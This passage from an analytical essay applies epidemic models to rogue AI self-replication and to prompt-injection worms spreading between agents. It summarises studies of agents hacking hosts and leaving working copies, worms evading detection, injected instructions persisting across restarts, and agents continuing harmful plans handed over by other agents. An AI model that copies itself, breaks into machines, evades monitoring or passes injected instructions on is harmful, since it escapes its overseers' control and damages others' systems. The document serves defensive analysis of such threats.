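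In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the whole process. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an AI agent had to take control of a second machine and leave a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets the model act. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused to take part. The Qwen models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size.

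| Model directing the attack | Took control of the target | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |

Breaking into a machine was often easier than leaving a working copy on it. Claude Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 runs but left a working copy in only two, mostly because it failed to transfer the model's files. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 left one in 29 of 36. OpenAI's models improved from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4 over seven months. Both companies now have stronger models, so the best current systems probably succeed more often.

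The 81% applies only to the first generation of copying, though. Claude and GPT run on their developers' computers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed the largest Qwen model instead. Qwen would then be the next attacker, and it succeeds far less often. After the first generation, R therefore depends on the skill of the model that gets copied, not the skill of the model that started the outbreak.

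Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. Each target had a different weakness. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. In a separate demonstration, the 27-billion-parameter model copied itself to three new machines in succession in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. But each copy had only one target, so a chain could not branch, and R could not have exceeded 1 however well the models performed.

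Refusals would lower R further. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 runs against the first target, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate from 19% to 7%. Defenders can't rely on refusals, because rewording the instructions sometimes prevented them, and anyone who has an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

### A worm on a network of 33 hosts

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan and colleagues released a worm from one machine into an isolated network of 33 virtual computers, set up to resemble a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, leaving the worm alone for seven days each time. On average, it gained administrative control of 23.1 hosts and started working copies on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Copies made further copies for about five generations in a typical run and seven at most.

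The AI worm gained about three hosts a day, which is slow compared with Slammer. At that rate, it would take five to six days to reach half the network. Infections grew roughly linearly at first, then more slowly as only difficult hosts remained. An outbreak well above the epidemic threshold should grow exponentially at the start, but a network of 33 hosts is too small for much exponential growth, and the copies reserved their targets so that no two attacked the same one. The linear growth is therefore weak evidence about how the worm would spread among thousands of machines.

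Conditions also favoured the worm. Every host had at least one weakness it could exploit, and none ran software to detect or block an attack. The network was flat, with no internal barriers. Guan and colleagues call the density of weak hosts artificial and say the study doesn't measure the worm's ability to find rare targets in a mostly hardened network. In the terms used here, they tested the worm at zero coverage, so its spread at higher coverage has to be calculated.

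### From success rates to a threshold

A copy causes new infections by trying other hosts, so

R = hosts tried per copy × vulnerable share × success per attempt

The vulnerable share, 1 − f, is the share of hosts that nobody has hardened. The formula is the same as the one for worms that try random addresses, except for an added factor to account for an AI often failing even against a vulnerable computer.

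Guan and colleagues' worm gained control in 44% of its attempts and started a copy on 88% of the hosts it controlled, so about 39% of attempts produced a new copy. If each copy tries 20 hosts before somebody removes it, an illustrative figure, then R is 20 × 0.44 × 0.88, or about 7.7, multiplied by the vulnerable share. R stays below 1 only if the vulnerable share is below about 13%, so the critical coverage is about 87%.

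That figure rests on several assumptions:

- Each copy tries 20 different hosts and can't tell beforehand which are vulnerable. A worm that could recognise hardened hosts and skip them would waste fewer attempts.
- It tries each host once. In the experiment, copies retried hosts that had defeated other copies. If repeated attempts eventually took over every vulnerable host, the limit would fall from 13% to 5%.
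- Hardened hosts never fall. This is harder to achieve than it was against Code Red, because a host may have several weaknesses and an AI worm needs only one.
- Vulnerable hosts are as easy to take over as those in the experiment. Active defences would lower the success rate and raise the limit.
- Every new copy can use a working model.

The two success rates are also uncertain. Difficult hosts account for many failed attempts, which lowers the 44% figure. Giving every host equal weight raises it to between 52% and 55%, and lowers the limit to about 11%. The 88% figure matches the ratio of copied to controlled hosts at the end of the week, so it may already include some retries.

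The vulnerable share can also change quickly, because a computer that counted as hardened last week may become vulnerable when a new flaw is published. Guan and colleagues added three hosts with flaws published after the model's training had ended, and gave the worm access to the descriptions of those flaws. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

The number of hosts tried is the least certain part of the calculation. It can't be estimated from the experiment, because 23.1 successes at a rate of 44% imply only about 50 attempts per run, or two or three per copy. The next table shows how much the limit changes if we assume other numbers. Its columns use the success rates of Palisade's largest Qwen model, Guan and colleagues' worm, and a perfect attacker.

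| Hosts tried per copy | Limit at 19% success | Limit at 39% success | Limit at 100% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None needed | 52% | 20% |
| 20 | 26% | 13% | 5% |
| 100 | 5% | 2.6% | 1% |
| 240 | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

Better hacking can lower the limit only so far. At 20 hosts per copy, even an attacker that always succeeded would need 5% of hosts to be vulnerable. The number of hosts tried has no such ceiling, and it depends heavily on how long a copy survives. Air and colleagues report that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. At one attempt an hour, a copy would try 20 hosts in less than a day and 240 in ten days, which is the median time companies take to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry report that Air and colleagues cite. If copies survived that long, 98% coverage would not stop Guan and colleagues' worm.

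### Machines that can run the model

The calculation so far assumes that every infected host can continue the attack. Code Red could run on any computer it could infect, but a large AI model needs a powerful graphics processor, or GPU, with a lot of memory. The largest Qwen model Air and colleagues used occupied about 119 gigabytes and ran on two data-centre GPUs. Most computers have nothing comparable, so a worm may take over many machines, few of which can run its model.

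Guan and colleagues designed their worm to get round part of this problem. Only 5 of the 33 hosts were meant to have a suitable GPU. Copies on the other 28 sent their prompts to a model running elsewhere, which let the worm infect even small smart devices. But each attempt by these copies still used processing time on somebody's GPU.

In the main runs, the researchers' own GPUs supplied that processing time, so the worm's supply didn't depend on capturing more. When Guan and colleagues separately tested its ability to capture more, on machines with real GPUs, the worm installed the model and started a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts (69%).

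To keep growing without outside help, the worm would have to capture GPU hosts faster than it lost them. The relevant R therefore counts only those hosts:

R = attempts per GPU host × vulnerable share × share of hosts with a suitable GPU × success per attempt

The attempts include those that other copies make using that host's model. Suppose each GPU host supports 20 attempts, every host is vulnerable, and targets are random. If 5 in 33 hosts have GPUs, R is 20 × 5/33 × 0.44 × 0.69, or about 0.92, so the worm would be slightly subcritical even without hardening. If only 1% of hosts had a suitable GPU, each would have to support about 330 attempts for R to reach 1.

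A worm could improve on this by looking for GPU hosts rather than choosing hosts at random, or by running its model through someone else's cloud account. Air and colleagues still think that finding reachable, vulnerable GPU servers would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. They expect it to ease as GPUs become more common and capable models get smaller.

Their results show the second trend. The older model runs on two data-centre GPUs and left a working copy in 19% of runs. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model is less than a quarter of that size and runs on one GPU, yet it left a working copy in 33%. They add that the best consumer graphics cards are becoming able to run models this small.

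A smaller model can spread better even if it is worse at hacking, because more hosts can run it. If only 1% of hosts can run a large model and every host can run a small one, the small model could break into hosts a hundredth as often per attempt and still have the same R, provided that it made as many attempts. It may make fewer, however, because small models on weak hardware are slow.

### Cheap home devices

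Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, argue in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They estimate that the number of infected devices would take days to double. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become a million in about two months. Defenders would have far more time than they had against Slammer, but they could not stop the spread by shutting down a single data centre.

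Researchers have tested parts of the self-copying process separately. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware, which suggests that unfamiliar devices would not be much of a barrier. The researchers also divided a 26-billion-parameter model among 15 Android television boxes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model alone.

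The combined boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. A token is a piece of text, usually shorter than a word. If an attempt to take over one device took 100,000 tokens, which is only an assumption, it would last three days. The group would need 15 more boxes to run a second copy of the model, and taking them over would last more than six weeks even if every attempt succeeded. A doubling time of days would require something faster, such as a capable model that fits on a single device.

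The copying test used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They call this a rough estimate, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

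Small models did better at the setup task when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Nolan reports that their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later generations. If every other step stayed the same, that improvement would nearly double R, which could take an outbreak from an R of 0.6 to above the threshold of 1.

The test was greatly simplified. The imitation devices accepted connections without a login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on success in the real world. The model directing the spread ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small to run it. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs and that the programs had instructions to spread. He argued that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still didn't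 demonstrate self-replication.

Kurtzer is right that no small model has yet spread by itself from one home device to another. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). The instruction to spread doesn't change the threshold, but the open connection matters a great deal because it made every device vulnerable and removed the step at which Guan and colleagues' worm failed most often. The result of four successes in five trials therefore can't be used as the success rate in the formula.

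Saxton's own experiment illustrates how much ability a model can lose as it shrinks. He put a model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and gave it a list of three household devices to control. It tried to switch on a nonexistent garage light that was not on the list. A model this small could run on a vast number of devices but could hardly plan an attack on any of them.

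### Traffic and detection

Sceptics also doubt that a worm carrying a large model could go unnoticed. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports experts' doubts about the models' size, the resources they need and the suspicious traffic that copying them would cause. A critic in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and notes that real networks have monitoring.

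The size of the files gives this objection some force. Sending 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. A defender who noticed the transfer could interrupt it before the new copy ran. Later detection would also help, because with Guan and colleagues' success rates, a copy removed after two attempts would cause fewer than 0.8 new infections on average, even if every host were vulnerable.

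Air and colleagues accept that the transfers, sudden GPU use and network scanning would be visible. They reply that companies working with AI routinely move large models, and that the agents in their tests transferred the files and set up the copies differently from run to run, which leaves no fixed pattern to look for. Some agents downloaded the model from a public website instead of sending it from the infected machine, and Guan and colleagues' worm sent no model to hosts without a GPU. Smaller models also weaken the objection. Saxton's was a 768-megabyte file, which would cross the same fast connection in about six seconds.

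Air and colleagues also argue that copying within an hour is much faster than the ten days companies typically take to detect an intruder. That comparison probably overstates the worm's advantage, because the ten-day figure covers intrusions in general, including those by people who take care to stay hidden. Few of those intruders move more than 100 gigabytes onto each machine they enter.

The experiments don't show how quickly defenders would notice a real worm. Palisade's targets had no intrusion detection, and Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding. A real worm might face more monitoring than in either experiment, but its makers would have a reason to make it harder to detect.

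## Harmful instructions that pass between AI agents

When a harmful instruction spreads, the host is a running AI agent rather than a computer. The instruction may be only a few sentences long, and the receiving agent already has a working model, so spreading it doesn't require large file transfers or captured GPUs. But the spread stops wherever agents reject the instruction or fail to pass it on.

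An early example was Morris II, a worm for AI email assistants that Cohen (2024) described in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. An infected assistant included the harmful text in emails it wrote, and those emails could infect the assistants that received them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, researchers tested the worm on 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees, and in one configuration about one in five emails from an infected assistant infected another assistant. At that rate, R would reach 1 if each infected assistant wrote to five new assistants before somebody cleaned it.

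Morris II ran only in controlled tests, but agents already encounter harmful instructions outside them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts aimed at AI readers that appeared within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. These posts exposed agents to harmful instructions, but the count doesn't show how many agents obeyed.

### Fan-out and pass-on probability

The Morris II calculation is an example of a general formula:

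R = fan-out × pass-on probability

Fan-out is the number of agents that read what an infected agent sends. The pass-on probability is the chance that a reader both follows the instruction and sends it to others. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, estimate the pass-on probability from published tests of how often leading models follow instructions hidden in material they read. The most resistant model in one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6, followed them 10.7% of the time, so R exceeds 1 once a message has ten readers. With 20 readers, a single infected agent would start a lasting outbreak 85% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed them 29.6% of the time, so R exceeds 1 with only four readers. The true pass-on probabilities are probably lower, because an agent may follow an instruction without passing it on.

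On a forum that every agent reads, the fan-out is the number of other agents on the forum. The next table shows how this affects R, starting from the 10.7% figure and assuming agents become 10 and then 100 times as resistant.

| Readers | R at 10.7% | R at 1.07% | R at 0.107% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10.7 | 1.07 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 107 | 10.7 | 1.07 |

If agents become ten times as resistant but move to a forum with ten times as many readers, R stays the same. With 1,000 readers and a pass-on probability of 1.07%, the critical coverage is still 91%. If all of the roughly 1,200 participants on the message board in the Hugging Face intrusion had read every message, a pass-on probability of 0.1% would have put R above 1.

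The formula describes only the start of an outbreak on a forum, because the second infected agent's posts reach the same readers as the first one's. Repeated posts matter most if the readers' resistance is leaky. In the *AgentWorm* trials, allowing up to three attempts instead of one raised the success rate from 54% to 78% against DeepSeek-V3.2, but only from 48% to 56% against GLM-5.

Wang and Saxena count only the readers of a single message. An infected agent may send many messages, so a full estimate has to include every agent it reaches before somebody cleans it. Reducing the number of agents it can reach lowers R as much as the same percentage reduction in the pass-on probability, and this limit doesn't depend on how well the model resists persuasion.

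### The AgentWorm projection

In March 2026, the AgentWorm researchers tested a self-spreading instruction on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal AI agents with more than 40,000 active copies. A trial succeeded only if the instruction stayed in the agent's settings, took effect after a restart, and then appeared in the agent's messages to others. The instruction succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5.

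To project an epidemic, the researchers combined these measured rates with two assumptions: that each infected agent contacts five others in every cycle of interaction, and that operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. Using the SIS model, they calculated

R0 = ln(1 + 5 × success rate) / −ln(1 − share cleaned)

The logarithms convert per-cycle figures into continuous rates. R0 is then 21 for Kimi-K2.5 and 32 for MiniMax-M2.5, which gives a critical coverage of about 95% to 97%.

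If operators clean half of the infected agents in each cycle, R0 falls to between 1.6 and 2.4, and the infected share settles at 37% to 58%. The critical coverage falls in the same range because both quantities equal 1 − 1/R0 in this model.

The next table keeps the measured success rate at 63% and changes the two assumptions. It gives the critical coverage in each case.

| Contacts per cycle | 5% cleaned per cycle | 50% cleaned per cycle |
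|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | None needed |
| 2 | 94% | 15% |
| 5 | 96% | 51% |
| 20 | 98% | 73% |

The share of agents that need hardening therefore ranges from none to nearly all, even when agents accept the instruction equally easily in every case. A defender would learn more by measuring how often agents contact each other and how long it takes to clean them than by running more attack trials.

The result also depends on the conversion to continuous rates, which lets a newly infected agent start infecting others within the same cycle. If each infected agent instead infects others once per cycle, and operators clean agents only at the end of it, R0 is 5 × success rate / share cleaned. With half cleaned per cycle, R0 is 4 to 8.4 and the critical coverage is 75% to 88%, much higher than the published model implies.

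Other features of the experiment probably make the projection too high. The test channels were quiet, whereas real ones have other messages competing for an agent's attention and people who might notice a suspicious request. The instruction also became vaguer when agents had to write it out themselves. Each further step then succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 86% to 96% when agents passed on an exact copy. This weakening would make R fall from one generation to the next even if nobody intervened.

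No infected agent removed the harmful instruction on its own. The instruction was still there at the end of all 90 trials, each with five restarts, so how long an agent stayed infected depended entirely on people or outside software.

### What counts as a hardened agent

The easiest way to harden an agent is to add a warning to its instructions. The AgentWorm researchers tested three levels of warning that OpenClaw users had published. Across four models, the attack's overall success rate fell from 65% without a warning to 55%, 53% and 37% with the three levels. Even if every agent had the strongest warning, R0 would still be about 20 with five contacts and 5% cleaning.

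In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) report that a brief warning worked much better, making agents almost completely immune. They studied ideas and goals that agents spread by persuading one another, including in teams of six agents working on a shared coding project. The two results may differ because the harmful text in the AgentWorm trials often reached the same trusted settings file as the warning, and agents gave both equal weight.

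Whether a harmful idea spreads also depends on which model the agents run. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that an ideology of AI supremacy over humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, such as a devotion to whales. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

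Some security settings protect an agent's owner but do little to protect anyone else. In the AgentWorm experiments, agents never carried out the harmful action when the commands they could run were restricted, but 70% still passed the instruction on, compared with 76% without the restriction. The setting therefore provides almost no herd immunity, like a vaccine that prevents illness but not transmission.

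Running an agent's tools in a sealed temporary workspace stopped the worm in every trial, because the instruction disappeared when the session ended. This would count as full protection against this worm. OpenClaw already includes the feature, but none of the 82 public configuration files the researchers examined enabled it.

### Spread through shared documents

Agents can also infect one another through shared documents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) reports simulations of this among personal assistants, each with its own user and private memory.

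The largest simulations started with 30 assistants and three infected documents and ran for up to 60 time steps. The researchers tested each of four models in three simulated populations. They traced who had infected whom, so they could estimate R directly instead of from assumed contacts. In the table, "early" covers assistants infected in the first 15 steps and "later" covers those infected in steps 16 to 30. A smaller k means infections are more unevenly distributed.

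| Model | Early R | Later R | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | Over 1,000 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| All four | 1.66 | Not given | 0.79 |

Each model's early R is estimated from only 19 to 30 infected assistants. A rough calculation from the table, which treats infections as independent, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 2.1 for the four models together. The interval for GPT-5.6 Luna alone is about 0.8 to 1.8, so that model could have been below the threshold of 1. Kimi-K2.6's early R is high largely because one assistant infected 19 others. Without that assistant, it would be about 1.4.

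R later fell below 1 because few uninfected assistants remained, not because anyone had contained the outbreak. Assistants infected late also had less time to infect others before the simulation ended, so the later values of R are too low.

Across all the runs, 53% of infected assistants infected no one, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Each of the three largest spreaders was the assistant whose documents had the most readers. Well-connected assistants were no easier to infect than others with a similar amount of work, with 93% of them eventually catching the instruction, compared with 92% of the less connected. They spread it more because they had more readers, which defenders can see in advance. Screening the most widely read documents would therefore work much like hardening the best-connected assistants.

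Documents also keep spreading an infection after the assistant that wrote them has stopped. In one run, a single document infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps, and it directly or indirectly caused 22 of the 30 infections. Resetting the memory of the assistant that wrote it would not have removed the document, so other assistants could have caught the instruction from it again after a reset.

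If we treat early R as R0, the critical coverage is about 40% for the four models together, and 24% to 53% for the models separately. These figures are probably too low. Many potential targets were already infected when the early cases passed the instruction on, so those cases could infect fewer others. Nobody cleaned the infected assistants, so each could have infected more in a longer simulation. The size of the outbreaks also suggests a higher R0. With an R0 of 1.6 and a tenth of hosts infected at the start, the SIR model predicts that about 70% would eventually catch the infection, but the outbreaks among GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro assistants reached 90% to 100%.

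### Estimating R0 for a real deployment

All these estimates start with an instruction that somebody designed to spread. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu and colleagues, September 2026) considers how an outbreak could begin without an attacker. It divides the process into mutation, contagion and recovery. Mutation means that an agent comes up with a harmful plan during ordinary work, and that plan can seed an outbreak. Mutation may be very rare for any one decision, but large populations make many decisions. If the chance is one in a million per decision and the agents make a million decisions a day, there is a 63% chance of at least one seed each day. Reducing mutation lowers the number of seeds but leaves R unchanged.

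Wu and colleagues studied contagion by giving agents 20 tasks in which a harmful action was possible. The table shows how often four models carried out the harmful action during normal work, after a direct request, and after taking over a task from another agent that was about to do it.

| Model | Normal task | Direct request | Unsafe task taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
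| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

An agent that almost never starts a harmful plan may therefore often continue one. Good behaviour on normal tasks and refusal of direct requests are both poor evidence of a low R0. If every agent that carried out the harmful action also passed the plan on, R would reach 1 with an average of only 1.1 to 2.5 handoffs per infected agent.

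But the probes covered a single handoff and didn't test whether agents passed the plan on, so they don't show that an outbreak would occur. The unsafe plans came from a model with weakened safeguards, and plans that arise naturally may be less persuasive. Each model attempted each task only once per condition. Seeing no harm in 20 normal tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, which is too imprecise to estimate how often seeds appear.

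Wu and colleagues recommend estimating R0 for each deployment, which would require tracking how often agents read one another's output, how often they adopt a harmful plan and pass it on, and how long they stay infected. Results from one set of models can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already scored near the maximum on commonly used robustness tests, while its earlier models were highly vulnerable to an AI system it had trained to attack them.

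Even contacts can be hard to count, because agents that are supposed to work separately may share a network or a storage area. Wu and colleagues examined 14 setups for testing agents. With the default settings of one tool, mini-SWE-agent, they could send data between two environments meant to be separate. Another tool, Harbor, gave each environment its own network, and the same kind of transfer failed. If agents had no other way to communicate, their R0 would be zero under Harbor but could be above 1 under mini-SWE-agent.

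## Attackers that adapt and cooperate

When attackers adapt or cooperate, defenders need to harden a larger share of computers than the simple critical coverage, 1 − 1/R0. That formula assumes a computer is either hardened or vulnerable, but owners harden computers against particular attacks, and an attacker who knows several can switch to another. Guan and colleagues' laboratory worm worked this way, looking for whatever weakness each computer had. An attacker may also pick out the computers that remain vulnerable, and copies of an AI may help one another.

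### Several ways in

Suppose an attacker can use any of m weaknesses, and defenders have closed each one on a share c of computers. If the weaknesses are independent, so that a computer with one of them is no more likely than any other to have the rest, the share of computers with all of them closed is c^m. R is then R0 × (1 − c^m), and it reaches 1 when

c = (1 − 1/R0)^(1/m)

At an R0 of 5 with ten weaknesses, defenders have to close each weakness on about 97.8% of computers. If they closed each one on 80%, only 11% of computers would be fully protected and R would be about 4.5. The table gives the required share for other illustrative values.

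| Weaknesses the attacker can use | Each closed on, at R0 = 5 | Each closed on, at R0 = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 89.4% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 95.6% | 98.6% |
| 10 | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| 50 | 99.6% | 99.9% |

A single worm could exploit several weaknesses long before AI. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues point out in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that the Nimda worm could spread through any of five weaknesses.

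In practice, weaknesses tend to occur on the same computers, because an owner who neglects one repair often neglects others. If the same 20% of computers had all ten weaknesses, closing each weakness on 80% of computers would be enough, at least with even mixing. In the worst case, no computer has more than one weakness, so each weakness can stay open on only 2% of computers and must be closed on 98%. The figure of 97.8%, which assumes that weaknesses are independent, is close to this worst case, so defenders who know that neglect is concentrated can aim somewhat lower.

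Layering defences, by contrast, lowers the share of computers that each defence has to cover. Suppose each of the ten weaknesses lies behind two barriers, and the attacker has to get past both. If the barriers fail independently, each has to be in place on only about 85% of computers.

### One flaw in many computers

Protection failures matter much more if they happen together. If R0 is 5 and 90% of computers run the same protective software, R is 0.5 while the software works. The software might be 90% reliable in either of two ways.

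- It fails on a random tenth of the computers that run it. Effective coverage is 81%, R is 0.95, and every outbreak dies out.
- It works on every computer 90% of the time, but for the other 10% an attacker knows a flaw that defeats it everywhere. R is then 5, and an outbreak that takes hold infects 99% of computers.

The average R is 0.95 in both cases, but only the shared flaw can lead to an epidemic. Coverage that relies on one product depends on nobody finding such a flaw, and counting protected computers doesn't measure how likely that is.

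Spreading the protected computers over several products makes failures smaller but more frequent. With two equally common products, each defeated 10% of the time, at least one is defeated 19% of the time. That raises R to at least 2.75, and an outbreak could infect about half of all computers or more. With ten products, R stays below 1, at 0.95, if one is defeated. But two or more are defeated about a quarter of the time, which raises R to at least 1.4, and an outbreak could then infect at least 14% of computers. This assumes that defenders can maintain ten products as well as one.

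That last assumption is the main argument for uniformity. Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, describes a choice between making all computers alike, so that an organisation can manage risk consistently, and making them different, so that some survive. He prefers variety, partly because a small risk per computer becomes a large one for an organisation. If one infected computer is enough to bring down an organisation with 5,000 identical ones, a risk of about 1 in 7,200 per computer gives an even chance of that happening. With 100,000 computers, a risk of about 1 in 144,000 is enough.

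### Software diversity

Software diversity means running different programs, or different versions of the same program, so that an attack on one fails on the rest. If there are v equally common variants and an attack works on only one, a random attempt reaches a suitable computer 1/v as often as before, so

R = R0/v

At an R0 of 5, six variants bring R down to 0.83 even if nobody has hardened anything.

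When Geer and colleagues wrote their paper, Microsoft Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers. They argued that backup computers offer little protection against a spreading attack if they have the same weaknesses as the originals. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry, which they thought would remove the danger of uniformity. By the formula, a 50% limit stops an attack on one system only if R0 is below 2. Geer later cited research by Sean Gorman and colleagues that found conditions worsened sharply when one platform reached 43% of communicating computers, which would correspond to an R0 of about 2.3. Code Red's R0 was 43, assuming a 24-hour lifetime, so defenders would have needed more than 43 variants to stop it.

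Writing 43 different operating systems is impractical, but software can create variety automatically by rearranging a program's code without changing what it does. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports Microsoft's March 2006 announcement that it would add this kind of diversity to Windows Vista. Geer felt vindicated but insisted that the risks of a near-monopoly had not changed. Automatic variety helps only against attacks that depend on the details it changes, so a stolen password would still work on every variant.

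Diversity also helps less on a network with hubs. In the earlier example, where 1% of computers have 300 connections and R is 15, ten variants would still leave each hub connected to about 30 computers of its own kind, and R would be 1.5. Combining diversity with hardened hubs works better. Hardening all the hubs with 90% effectiveness left R at 1.6, and using two variants as well would reduce it to 0.8.

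All of this assumes that an attack works on only one variant. If each copy can infect w of the v variants, R is R0 × w/v. With ten variants and an R0 of 5, R is 0.5 for a copy that can infect one variant, 1 for a copy that can infect two, and 5 for a copy that can infect all ten. An attacker who instead releases ten separate worms, each limited to one variant, gains much less. Each worm has an R of 0.5, so the result is ten times as many outbreaks, each of them small.

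An AI that works out a new attack for each computer is closer to the copy that can break into every software variant. Diversity might still slow it down if unfamiliar software takes longer to break into, because each copy would then make fewer attempts before it is removed. How much this lowers R depends on the AI's skill as well as the number of variants.

### Attackers that choose their targets

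Herd immunity is weaker against a program that can recognise hardened computers and skip them.

Suppose R0 is 5, and checking whether a computer is vulnerable takes 1% as long as attacking it. A copy has to check 1/(1 − f) computers, on average, to find a vulnerable one, so

R = 5/(1 + 0.01/(1 − f))

At 80% coverage, R is still about 4.8, and it doesn't fall to 1 until coverage reaches 99.75%. The hardened computers are as safe as before, but they no longer do much to protect the others. If an attack takes an hour, this illustration assumes that a check takes 36 seconds, which is not demanding for software. Checks will be less reliable for weaknesses that show up only when someone tries to exploit them.

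An attacker may also direct its copies from outside the outbreak. *Beyond Herd Immunity Against Strategic Attackers* (2020) models a network where computers can catch an infection from one another or directly from an attacker who searches for vulnerable machines. The few machines that remain vulnerable become easy targets, so their owners have reason to protect them even if everybody else has protected theirs.

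In *Contaminação Epidêmica em Redes*, Rufino, Menasché and colleagues apply an earlier version of the model to 56 computers that all connect to one another. The attacker can cause up to 10 infections per unit of time and divides this capacity equally among the unhardened computers. Each infected neighbour multiplies a computer's infection rate by 1.09. An infected computer recovers after one unit of time on average and can then catch the infection again.

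| Unhardened computers | Share of time each is infected | Average number infected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 0.9 |
| 11 | 60% | 6.6 |
| 21 | 55% | 11.6 |
| 31 | 60% | 18.6 |

A lone unhardened computer is in the most danger because it faces the attacker's whole capacity. The risk to each unhardened computer falls as others share the attacks, then rises again once infection between computers becomes more important. Throughout the table, the total number infected rises with the number of unhardened computers, so hardening still benefits the network as a whole even where it increases the danger to the computers left unhardened.

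The model also has a tipping point. Suppose owners think hardening is worth the cost only if their computers would otherwise be infected more than 60% of the time. With 11 or fewer unhardened computers, the remaining owners have reason to harden theirs too, and coverage rises to 100%. With 12 to 30, they don't, and the number of unhardened computers rises to about 30. A temporary subsidy that pushed coverage past 80% could lead the remaining owners to harden their computers without further subsidy. If there were no subsidy, coverage might settle near 46%.

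The evidence that owners behave like this is thin. Rufino and colleagues looked at which versions of 28 products people ran on industrial control systems. They classed users of seven products as following others in upgrading and users of two as doing the opposite, with no clear pattern for the other 19. The classification depends only on whether the newer or the older version peaked later, and that order could have many causes.

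The attacker in this model treats all unhardened computers alike, though some are worth much more than others. *Network Security under Heterogeneous Cyber-Risk Profiles and Contagion* (Botteghi, Centonze and colleagues, 2026) combines contagion with a contest in which attackers and defenders value parts of a network differently. A rogue AI might care most about computers with powerful processors, for instance, while the network's owners worry more about machines that hold customer records. Defenders who protected only what they valued could leave the attacker's preferred targets open.

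### Copies that cooperate

If AI systems cooperate to add members to their group, a large group may grow while a small one shrinks. Here, "copies" means all new members, whether they are copies of the same model or other AI systems that the group recruits. Crawley and Tanaka's model, which has six quantities, gives the critical size at which growth begins.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of active copies |
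| τ | Average duration of an attempt to add more |
| κ | Average number of new copies per existing copy after a successful attempt |
| μ | Share of existing copies lost during one attempt |
| q | Probability that a copy working alone succeeds |
| p(N) | Probability that N copies working together succeed |

If copies work alone, they add κqN new copies during each attempt and lose μN, on average. The population changes at the rate

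τ × dN/dt = N × (κq − μ)

It grows if κq exceeds μ. This is the ordinary epidemic threshold, because a copy lasts 1/μ attempts on average and adds κq copies per attempt, so R = κq/μ. The threshold doesn't depend on the size of the population.

If all the copies work on one shared attempt, p(N) replaces q:

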